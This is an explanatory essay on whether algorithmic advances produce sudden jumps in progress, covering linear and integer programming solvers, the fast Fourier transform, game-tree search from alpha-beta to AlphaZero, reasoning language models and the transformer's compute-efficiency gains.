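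Karmarkar's claims for his algorithm grew before outsiders could check them. In *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, Shanno (2012) recalls Karmarkar telling a Boston meeting in 1985 that it would be 50 or 100 times as fast as the best simplex programs. Many in the audience were skeptical. At the same meeting, Margaret Wright showed that his method was a special case of the barrier method, which Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick had developed in the 1960s.

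AT&T built a commercial product, KORBX, which combined an interior-point program with an eight-processor supercomputer and cost several million dollars. In 1988 the company announced a patent on Karmarkar's method. When AT&T's test results finally appeared, Shanno, Irvin Lustig and Roy Marsten compared KORBX with their own program, OB1, and KORBX did poorly. A member of the KORBX team told Shanno that instead of Karmarkar's method, the product used a simpler one that the Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin had published in 1967.

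Shanno was a competitor, and AT&T had threatened his business with its patent. But Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, also describes KORBX as largely unsuccessful, although he too was a rival, as the founder of CPLEX. He attributes KORBX's end to better barrier programs and faster simplex programs, including CPLEX. Karmarkar's work had revived interest in the whole field, and part of the resulting effort went into the simplex method, which he had set out to replace.

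Forecasters were therefore right that interior-point methods would matter, and by 2012 these methods were increasingly the fastest choice for large linear programs. But good, widely available software took about seven years to arrive, and the successful interior-point methods descended from the barrier method of the 1960s. The simplex method also improved too much for a 50-fold lead to last.

### The 43,000-fold gain

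In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers cited a much larger speedup. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quote the example, which came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

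The figures match an experiment described in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015). The problem had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started running the 1988 version of CPLEX on a computer of the day, and it took 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 times from software alone. The 82-year figure appears to be the 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to allow for the slower computers of 1988.

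All three versions solved the problem with Dantzig's original form of the simplex method. The gains came from better ways to choose the next corner, to store tables that consist mostly of zeros, and to avoid repeating arithmetic. By 1997 these improvements had already made the method about 480 times as fast on this problem, a far larger speedup than Karmarkar had claimed for the algorithm he proposed as its replacement.

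This problem was unusually favorable, though. Across Bixby's whole collection, the average algorithmic gain from 1988 to 2004 was about 3,300-fold, using the fastest of three methods for each problem. Sherry and Thompson also warn that linear programming may not be typical of algorithms.

### Integer programming and the jump of 1998

Many business problems need whole-number answers. For example, an airline can't assign half a crew. A linear program with this requirement is called an integer program, or a mixed-integer program if only some of the numbers have to be whole. Every problem in NP, including SAT, reduces to integer programming.

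Solvers start by ignoring the whole-number requirement. If the solution to the resulting linear program has x = 2.5, the solver creates two new problems, one with x ≤ 2 and one with x ≥ 3, and continues until it has found a whole-number solution and shown that no better one exists. This procedure, called branch and bound, may solve thousands of linear programs, so a faster linear-programming method also speeds up integer programming. When CPLEX's version of the dual simplex method matured in 1994, integer programs ran nearly 5.5 times as fast.

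Cutting planes reduce the number of branches. An example in Bixby's slides asks for the largest x + y, where x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Branch and bound never finishes, because whenever it restricts one variable, the other can take a new fractional value. But dividing the constraint by two gives x + y ≤ 0.5, and x + y must be a whole number, so x + y ≤ 0. This extra constraint, or cut, removes the fractional answers without removing any valid one, and solves the problem at once. A customer had sent Bixby a 51-variable model with this flaw, and branch and bound had made no progress on it after 32 million subproblems.

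Dantzig and two colleagues used cutting planes, or cuts, on a 42-city traveling salesman problem in 1954, and researchers developed the theory over the next thirty years. In the 1980s some modified commercial programs to show that cuts worked on real problems, but commercial solvers still relied on branch and bound from the 1970s. In 1998 Bixby's team put as many of the neglected ideas as possible into one version of CPLEX, which ran more than ten times as fast as the previous version. On one supply-chain problem, the 1997 version took 3,466 seconds and nearly 490,000 subproblems, while the 2007 version, with 215 cuts, took 0.63 seconds and 12 subproblems.

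This gain was sudden and came without a new discovery, but solvers were already improving too fast for it to count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) fits Bixby's data with a steady doubling every 13 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 3.6 years of progress.

### How much solvers improved overall

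In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best from around 2020 and found a slower average pace of improvement than Bixby had. The table shows both sets of results, counting only gains from software.

| Measure | Period | Total gain | Average yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, Bixby's production problem | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 2.04 |
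| Linear programming, Bixby's average | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.66 |
| Integer programming, Bixby's average | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | 1.90 |
| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.12 |
| Integer programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.22 |

Progress in linear programming did slow down. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had barely improved since 2004. For integer programming, much of the difference between Bixby's estimate of improvement and that of Koch and colleagues comes from how they measured it. Bixby compared each solver version with the next, using the models that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the gains. Koch and colleagues compared the oldest and newest solvers directly, and their average covers only problems that both could solve within a day, which leaves out the problems on which the old solvers did worst.

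The choice of method can change the estimated speedup several hundredfold. Koch and colleagues cite a test in which Andrea Lodi directly compared the first and last CPLEX versions from Bixby's test on a similar collection of models. The average speedup was only 68-fold, but the old version solved just 15% of the models within the time limit. If Lodi followed the usual practice of counting the time limit as the solving time for the unsolved models, 68 is an underestimate.

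The number of newly solvable problems is more informative. Of 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average (geometric mean). Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers much less, since they usually either finished within two hours or didn't finish within a day.

These gains significantly helped airlines, power grids and supply chains, but they didn't bring a general jump in AI. By 2015 Bixby put the software gain in integer programming since 1991 at over a million-fold, and hardware had multiplied it further. But as with SAT, someone still had to write out each problem in advance, and language models don't learn by solving integer programs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that gradient-based training,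 which language models use, is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee an optimum. It also states that "no single technique explains the gains" in solvers, which suggests that even a million-fold improvement need not come from one breakthrough.

### Linear programming on graphics chips

Solvers for very large linear programs have been improving quickly again since the early 2020s. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) describes solvers that keep two lists, one of planned amounts and one of prices for the limited resources. If a bakery's plan uses too much oven time, for example, the price of oven time rises, and the next plan uses less. The method repeats this until the plan and prices settle. Each step mostly involves multiplying a table of constraints by a list of numbers, which graphics chips can do very quickly.

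Which method is faster depends on the chip. On 20 large problems, before any simplification, the best version of this method on an ordinary processor took an average of 736 seconds, while an interior-point method in the commercial solver Gurobi took 416. On a graphics chip, this method took 91 seconds. Koch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, no leading solver used graphics chips as of 2020, because solvers work with tables that are almost all zeros.

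The advantage depends on what users need. Commercial solvers first simplify a problem by removing redundant constraints and variables. With that step included, Gurobi's interior-point method averaged 4.7 seconds over 383 problems, and the fastest graphics-chip method averaged 5.0. For much more exact answers, Gurobi averaged 5.0 seconds and the graphics-chip method averaged 18.1. The graphics chip had about 100 times the peak arithmetic speed of the processor that ran Gurobi.

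The gains are largest on very large problems. A problem called zib03, with 29 million variables, took 139 days to solve in 2009 and 16.5 hours by about 2020. Lu and Yang report that a solver running on a graphics chip finishes it in under 15 minutes, although such solvers often stop at a less exact answer.

Later improvements have been smaller but frequent. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports speedups of 1.3 to 3.1 times over an earlier GPU solver. *Presolving for GPU-Accelerated First-Order LP Solvers* (2026) adds a light simplification step that substantially reduces the total time, but the step runs mostly in sequence and sometimes takes a significant share of that time. Amdahl's law applies here too, because a faster solver increases that share.

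The newest approach, from *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (Baicev, Park and colleagues, 2026), runs up to about 16 versions of the method on the same problem at once and stops when one finishes. A chip spends much of its time fetching the table of constraints from memory, and it can fetch the table once for all versions. On smaller problems, 16 versions therefore take little longer than one. This makes the solver up to five times as fast on a set of benchmark problems.

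### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes a series of n measurements, such as the loudness of a sound at successive moments, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. The direct method uses all n measurements for each frequency, so it takes about n² steps.

The fast Fourier transform avoids repeated work. Take four measurements, a, b, c and d. Two of the four outputs are

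- a + b + c + d = (a + c) + (b + d)
- a − b + c − d = (a + c) − (b + d)

The sums a + c and b + d each appear twice, so a program needs to compute each only once. The other two outputs share a − c and b − d in the same way. The fast method takes 8 additions and subtractions, compared with 12 for the direct method. For a longer series, the algorithm splits the measurements into those in odd and even positions, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It splits and transforms each half in the same way, which makes log₂ n rounds of about n steps each.

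For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20:

- direct method: n² = 10¹² steps
- fast method: n · log₂ n ≈ 2 × 10⁷ steps

That is 50,000 times fewer steps, which cuts the time from 11.6 days to 20 seconds at a million steps a second. Each step is about as simple as before, so the new method becomes faster even at very small input sizes, and the gain is available in practice. With only 2,048 measurements, the gain is still about 186-fold.

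Sherry and Thompson found that the median algorithm family improved by 15% a year for inputs of a million items. At that rate, a 50,000-fold gain equals about 77 years of progress, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity in the speed of this one procedure.

The algorithm became well known partly by chance. In 1963 the IBM physicist Richard Garwin sat near the statistician John Tukey at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers. Tukey was writing out a fast way to calculate Fourier transforms. Garwin wanted to detect Soviet underground nuclear tests from distant ground vibrations, which meant analyzing long records from many instruments. That year's test-ban treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

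Garwin asked IBM for a programmer and got James Cooley, a mathematician who had recently joined the company. He told Cooley he needed the program to study the magnetic orientation of atoms in a helium crystal, and didn't mention nuclear tests. Cooley treated the job as a low priority until Garwin pressed him. Cooley and Tukey published the method in a five-page paper in 1965. IBM chose not to seek a patent, and Garwin urged scientists in other fields to try it. Anyone with a computer could test the speedup on their own data, and the method spread within a few years.

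Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out essentially the same algorithm as the 1965 fast Fourier transform around 1805, while calculating the orbits of asteroids, but it was published only after his death, in Latin and in unfamiliar notation. In one of his examples, splitting 12 observations into groups reduces the work from about 144 steps to about 84. Others rediscovered versions of the idea, including Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos in 1942. The method became important only when digital computers began to produce and process long series of measurements. The 1965 algorithm was therefore a jump over the methods most people were using, but not over the best one already found.

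Most later uses of the fast Fourier transform were unrelated to bombs or helium. In 1966 Richard Ernst and Weston Anderson used Fourier transforms to identify chemicals by their magnetic signals much faster than before, and from the 1970s related methods produced medical scans. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the fast transform to multiply very large numbers. The 1992 JPEG image format uses a close relative of the transform, and a 1999 Wi-Fi standard uses the fast transform itself to send data on many frequencies at once. Many speech-recognition systems use it to turn sound into frequencies before a neural network processes them. These uses also needed cheap chips, scanners or learning methods, so nobody could have predicted them from the speedup alone.

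### Why the forecasts missed

The forecasts were both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Fiacco and McCormick mentioned linear programming when they wrote about barrier methods in 1968, but they didn't pursue it because they thought the simplex method would be faster. They were probably right at the time. Computers had little memory, and nobody had developed good ways to solve the large systems of equations that arise at each step of a barrier method, but both obstacles later disappeared.

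Experts also underestimated the tools they already had. Bixby recalls that in the 1980s people generally felt that linear-programming software had matured after nearly forty years and that the simplex method was unlikely to improve much. He also thinks that, before 1998, leading researchers would have denied that an off-the-shelf solver could soon handle a large share of real integer programs. If an old method keeps improving, a forecast that compares a new method with the old one's current version will overstate the new method's lead.

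The delay between an idea and its practical effect varied enormously:

| Idea | Published | Widespread practical effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method | 1979 | none in everyday solvers | – |
| Barrier method for linear programs | 1968 | around 1991 | about 23 years |
| Karmarkar's method | 1984 | around 1991, through barrier methods | about 7 years |
| Cutting planes | from 1954 | 1998 | up to 44 years |
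| Fast Fourier transform | 1965 | late 1960s | a few years |

The best early evidence of an algorithm's practical value was a fair test on real problems. When the ellipsoid method made headlines, nobody had shown that it could beat a good simplex program. Bell Labs had tested Karmarkar's method but for years published too little for others to check the results. The fast Fourier transform was easy to program and test, and its advantage was already large on the data scientists had.

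## Search: from game playing to language models

Games make it easy to test an algorithm fairly, because two programs can play each other thousands of times. Game programs depend on search, which means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves to choose the most promising one. Planners and theorem provers also rely on search, so a much better general search method could in principle improve many abilities at once. The two best-known advances in game search are alpha-beta pruning, from the 1950s, and Monte Carlo tree search, from 2006. AI developers have tried to extend Monte Carlo tree search to language models.

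### How alpha-beta pruning works

A chess program looks a fixed number of half-moves (single turns by one player) ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side picks the move that is best for it. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's two replies lead to positions that score 5 and 8 for White. Black would choose the 5, so the move is worth 5. After White's second move, the first reply the program examines leads to a score of 3. Black can therefore hold White to 3 or less, and White should prefer the first move whatever Black's other replies lead to. The program skips those replies and still finds the same best score as a full search.

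The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. It is largest when the best move always comes first. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's formula for this case. With b moves in every position and a search d half-moves deep, the program has to score

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it has to check every reply by Black. To prove that White can't get more, it needs only one good reply to each White move. Each proof branches at every other turn, which halves the exponent, and the two proofs share one line of play.

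A chess position has about 35 moves on average, which gives these numbers:

| Half-moves ahead | All positions | Alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 2,800 trillion | 105 million |

A program that examines a million positions a second needs 26 days to search eight half-moves ahead without pruning, and three seconds with alpha-beta pruning in the best case. If the program tries the worst moves first, alpha-beta saves nothing. But simple rules, such as trying captures first, bring real programs close to the best case, and many have come within 50% of the smallest possible search. Pruning adds only a few comparisons per position, so it helps even in shallow searches.

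Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, can be used to estimate how much alpha-beta improved playing strength. A player rated 200 points higher scores about 76% of the available points. Grace cites tests from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against each other. Each extra half-move of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. A full search of four half-moves evaluates 1.50 million positions, while alpha-beta at its best can search seven half-moves by evaluating 1.54 million. At 200 points each, the three extra half-moves would add about 600 points, which is 16 years of progress at the long-run average of 37.6 points a year.

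By that estimate, adding alpha-beta to a mature field would have caused a moderate discontinuity. But the field was so new that there was hardly any earlier trend for this enormous gain to break. Researchers described pruning in 1958, only a year after Alex Bernstein's program became able to play a full game of chess, and John McCarthy's group at MIT may have had the idea earlier. Some early versions also missed part of the saving because they kept track of only one side's best score.

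### The record in chess

AI Impacts illustrates what it means by a discontinuity with a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings, which it estimates was equal to a little over five years of progress. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008, lowers the estimate to four years, and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

Some of the jump came from hardware. Both readings use a Swedish rating list on which the best program had gained about 50 points a year, so a lead of four or five years is 200 to 250 points. Grace found that the list introduced faster computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place, and that the average program gained 120 points at the time. Subtracting those 120 points leaves 80 to 130, or about two years of progress. Two other lists showed a jump around the same time without changing their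 hardware, so faster computers don't explain all of the gain.

Progress was otherwise so regular that Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used it to argue that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms sometimes produce slower gains in performance. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is exponential. The objection has some merit, because every 400 points multiply the predicted odds of winning by ten.

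Running new software on old hardware, or the reverse, helps separate their contributions. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, by slowing it to the speeds of older computers. On a 1997 home computer, it would have matched Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM needed the supercomputer Deep Blue to beat him that year, and other programs didn't reach his level on home computers until about 2006. Better algorithms could therefore have brought this level of play to home computers about ten years earlier.

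The same test shows that the value of a speedup depends heavily on how many positions a program already searches. An eightfold speedup added 813 points when Stockfish 8 had been examining about 4,300 positions per move, but only 62 when it had been examining 2.2 million. The exact figures are noisy, and another program's results looked quite different, but both programs gained less from extra speed once they were searching millions of positions.

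In a follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the blogger tested Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one, which implies that the software improved about 1.5-fold a year. Good home computers became about eight times as fast over the same period. That speedup closed 30 to 50% of the gap in strength, depending on the rating list, and algorithms accounted for the rest. The test covered only fast games.

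Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give hardware much more of the credit. They compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs from 1990 on:

| Game | Elo gain per tenfold computing power | Variation in strength that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 88% |
| Go | 246 | 49% |

The chess figure probably overstates the role of hardware. Later programs had both faster computers and better algorithms, so a comparison that includes only computing power attributes to hardware some of the gains from better algorithms. Swapping one while holding the other fixed avoids this problem, although the swap covers only eight years.

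### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta didn't work well for Go. Go has about 200 possible moves per turn, so even in the best case a search of six half-moves has to score 16 million positions, nearly 190 times as many as in chess. Programmers also had no good way to score a Go position. Counting pieces works fairly well in chess, but the best scoring rules for Go were only as good as a beginner's judgment. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. A faster version of alpha-beta would probably have done little too.

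Monte Carlo tree search avoids scoring unfinished positions by playing games to the end. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, describe four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. **Descent:** from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves through a stored tree of positions until it reaches the edge of the tree.
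2. **Roll-out:** it plays the rest of the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides.
3. **Update:** it adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position on the path it followed.
4. **Growth:** it adds the first new position to the tree.

The score in the descent step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has barely tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), adapted a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts:

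score = W/N + C · √(ln T / N)

Here N is how often the program has tried the move from this position, W is how many of those games it won, T is the number of games through this position, and C is a constant that sets how much to explore. This is how it works after 100 games with C = 1:

| Move | Tries | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
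| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries move C next, although C has the worst record, because ten games are weak evidence. If C keeps losing, its score soon falls below the others.

On artificial game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the new method needed about b^(d/2) games to settle on the right move, a growth rate similar to alpha-beta's. It was important because it worked without a scoring rule and gave a reasonable answer if stopped early, advantages that running-time exponents don't measure.

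The method worked on small boards first. Coulom built one of the earliest versions into the program Crazy Stone. At a 2006 tournament in Turin, the program scored 17 out of 20 on a 9-by-9 board but only 2 out of 10 on the full 19-by-19 board, according to the results listed in *Crazy Stone*.

Full-board play then improved quickly. Go players have kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as they improve, and then dan ranks, which count up. One rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free extra move for the weaker player. Gelly and colleagues report that the strongest earlier programs ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server, and that by about 2011 the program Zen had reached 4 dan, in the top 5% of ranked players. Programs had therefore gained nine ranks in about five years. Grace found that they had improved by a bit under one stone a year in the 1990s. At that rate, the same gain would have taken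 about ten years, so it came about five years early. This was a big gain, but it fell short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a discontinuity.

Several other ideas contributed. The program MoGo, for example, pooled results for the same move across related positions. In one case, this raised the number of games used to evaluate a move from one to nine. With this addition, MoGo played best with C set to zero, which removed the exploration bonus. The new method also made faster hardware useful again, since many processors can play out games at the same time, and MoGo ran on 800 cores.

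Monte Carlo tree search soon spread to other board games, scheduling and planning. Programs that used it also came to dominate the general game playing competition, in which a program has to play games it hasn't seen before.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks trained on human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself. One network picked out moves worth exploring, and another estimated who would win from a position. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016.

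How far AlphaGo was ahead of trend depends on the comparison. David Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) rated AlphaGo on a single machine about 960 Elo points above the best earlier program. Thompson and colleagues put the average gain in Go at 84 points a year, so that lead equals about 11 years of progress at that rate. But matches between programs can exaggerate differences in strength. The best earlier programs needed a handicap of about four stones against top professionals, which is about four years of progress at one stone a year.

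AlphaGo also had far more resources than its predecessors. According to computer-go.info, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its match against Fan Hui. Its main idea had precursors too, since other programmers had begun trying neural networks in Go in late 2014.

In 2017 DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, at 5,185 points. Without search, its network was rated 3,055. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, but only because the network had learned to judge positions well enough to guide it.

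AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Fortune (2018) reported DeepMind's claim that no earlier program had mastered more than one of these games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so only the method carried over between games. AI Impacts didn't investigate whether this was a discontinuity, but asked whether anyone had worked on playing many games with one system before. People had done so for the general game playing competition, although their programs were much weaker and had little time to prepare for each game.

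In chess, AlphaZero's lead was small. It beat Stockfish 8 by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match, with the rest drawn. Its 57% score equals a lead of about 50 Elo points, or roughly one year of progress. The many draws may hide part of the difference in strength, but this result doesn't support the objection from some of Princeton CITP's readers that AlphaZero broke the steady trend. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to score positions, as AlphaZero does, but kept alpha-beta instead of adopting AlphaZero's search.

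### What carried over beyond games

Combining tree search with learned judgment works well where a program can list the possible moves and check the result. AlphaTensor used this combination to search for ways to multiply matrices. In 2018 Marwin Segler and colleagues used it to plan chemical syntheses, with known types of reaction as the moves. Their program found routes for almost twice as many molecules as a traditional search and was thirty times as fast.

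Search was harder to apply to language models than to games. In its R1 paper of January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts to improve a language model. DeepSeek split answers into steps, searched over them with a learned estimate of each step's value, and trained the model on the results. Search could improve answers when the model was in use, but repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the model.

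DeepSeek gave two reasons. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and when DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. Training a model to judge a half-finished argument was also very hard. Go programmers had a similar problem before 2006 because they couldn't score unfinished positions. Faster search wouldn't have solved either of DeepSeek's problems.

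DeepSeek had more success with a simpler method. The model writes several complete answers to a question, a program checks the final results, and training makes the better answers more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. As in a roll-out, only the final result counts, but the method needs no tree and no scores for unfinished work. Trained this way, the model learned to write longer solutions and to go back and correct its mistakes.

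### Reasoning models as a candidate jump

Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work longer before they answer, are the nearest recent case of a broad gain from one change. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's results are useful for measuring the gain, because R1 and the company's ordinary chat model, V3, start from the same base model. The table shows their scores in percent:

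| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

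The gains were very large in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers during training, and small or negative elsewhere. V3 had already learned from the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, so the table may understate the gains. OpenAI saw a similar pattern with o1-preview, whose answers human raters preferred to those of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

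Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models improved performance on some mathematics and science tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model allowed to work longer could beat a model 14 times its size for the same total computation, but only on questions that the small model already sometimes got right. On the hardest questions, a larger model helped more.

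At threefold progress a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress, which is a big step for one change in method but much less than ten years. A model that writes twenty times as much text per answer also needs about twenty times as much computation for each answer, so the improvement partly comes from using more computation to run the model instead of to train it.

### Whether the trend broke or bent

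The trend broke on competition mathematics. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 12% of the AIME 2024 problems. Four months later, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74%.

Progress on longer software tasks was much smoother. The research group METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. These are approximate figures from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

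| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 18 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | yes | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | no | 28 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | yes | just under an hour |

The first reasoning model was only slightly ahead of the best ordinary one, and a new ordinary model overtook it a month later. METR found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the increase from 18 minutes to nearly an hour would have taken almost a year, but it took eight months. In a 2026 update, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

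This looks like a change in slope without a sudden jump, whereas Epoch AI's curves also showed a one-off jump on three of four measures. The tasks may explain the difference, since a long software task requires many skills besides solving a hard, self-contained problem.

Early prototypes may explain why reasoning models did not produce a larger jump. A new idea usually works poorly at first, and developers improve it in stages. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that giving a model examples of step-by-step solutions raised its score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%, without extra training. OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before it previewed o1. The preview solved 45% of the AIME problems, compared with 74% for the full version released in December 2024.

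But prototypes make progress look more gradual only to people who can see them. If OpenAI had kept its method secret until the full version was ready, the public would have seen a larger jump in mathematics. Developers also tend to test ideas on small models and do large training runs only occasionally, so one release can include several improvements.

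## Learning methods: the transformer and compute efficiency

A language model's abilities come from training, which gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts text better. One training run produces everything the model can do, from translation to programming, so a better training method improves all of it together. SAT solvers and tree search, by contrast, are tools that a program calls, and someone must first write each task as a formula or list its possible moves. A breakthrough in learning methods could therefore affect a much wider range of tasks than one in SAT or linear programming. The two strongest candidates so far are AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use.

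### How loss falls with computation

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a 20% chance would have a loss of 1.6.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Researchers fit them to the results of many training runs. A well-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

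loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations. A model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations and reaches a loss of 2.58. With ten times the computation, split evenly between more weights and more text, the loss is 2.32, and with a hundred times it is 2.13. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

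A method with a compute-equivalent gain of k helps a developer as much as multiplying the training compute by k. With a tenfold gain, the run in the example would reach 2.32 instead of 2.58 with the same compute, or reach 2.58 with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the gain multiplied by the actual computation "effective compute".

Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a small reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in computation. Under this formula, a method that removes 10% of the loss above the floor helps as much as doubling the computation.

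### What the transformer changed

Before 2017 the best language models were recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers that serves as its memory. Information from the start of a page has to remain in that list through hundreds of updates to be usable at the end.

A transformer connects each token directly to the earlier ones through a calculation called attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores each token so far by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the next word is a verb, which has to agree with "keys". If "keys" scores 3, "cabinet" 1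 and the other three words 0, the weights are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, which puts 78% of the weight on "keys", 11% on "cabinet" and about 4% on each of the others. The calculation would work the same way if "keys" were a thousand words back.

Attention also made training parallel. A training text already exists in full, so a transformer can practice predicting every token in it during a single pass. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM has to take 1,000 steps one after another. A transformer with 30 layers takes 30, and each consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics chips. (When it writes new text, a transformer still produces one token at a time.)

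Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent translation networks since 2014. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, dropped the recurrent part. Its transformer scored 28.4 on a 100-point scale for English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier systems. That was a clear improvement, but few readers would have guessed from it how important the design would become.

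### A sevenfold gain, from published results

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. In this law, better methods make each weight and each token slightly more effective every year. By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year.

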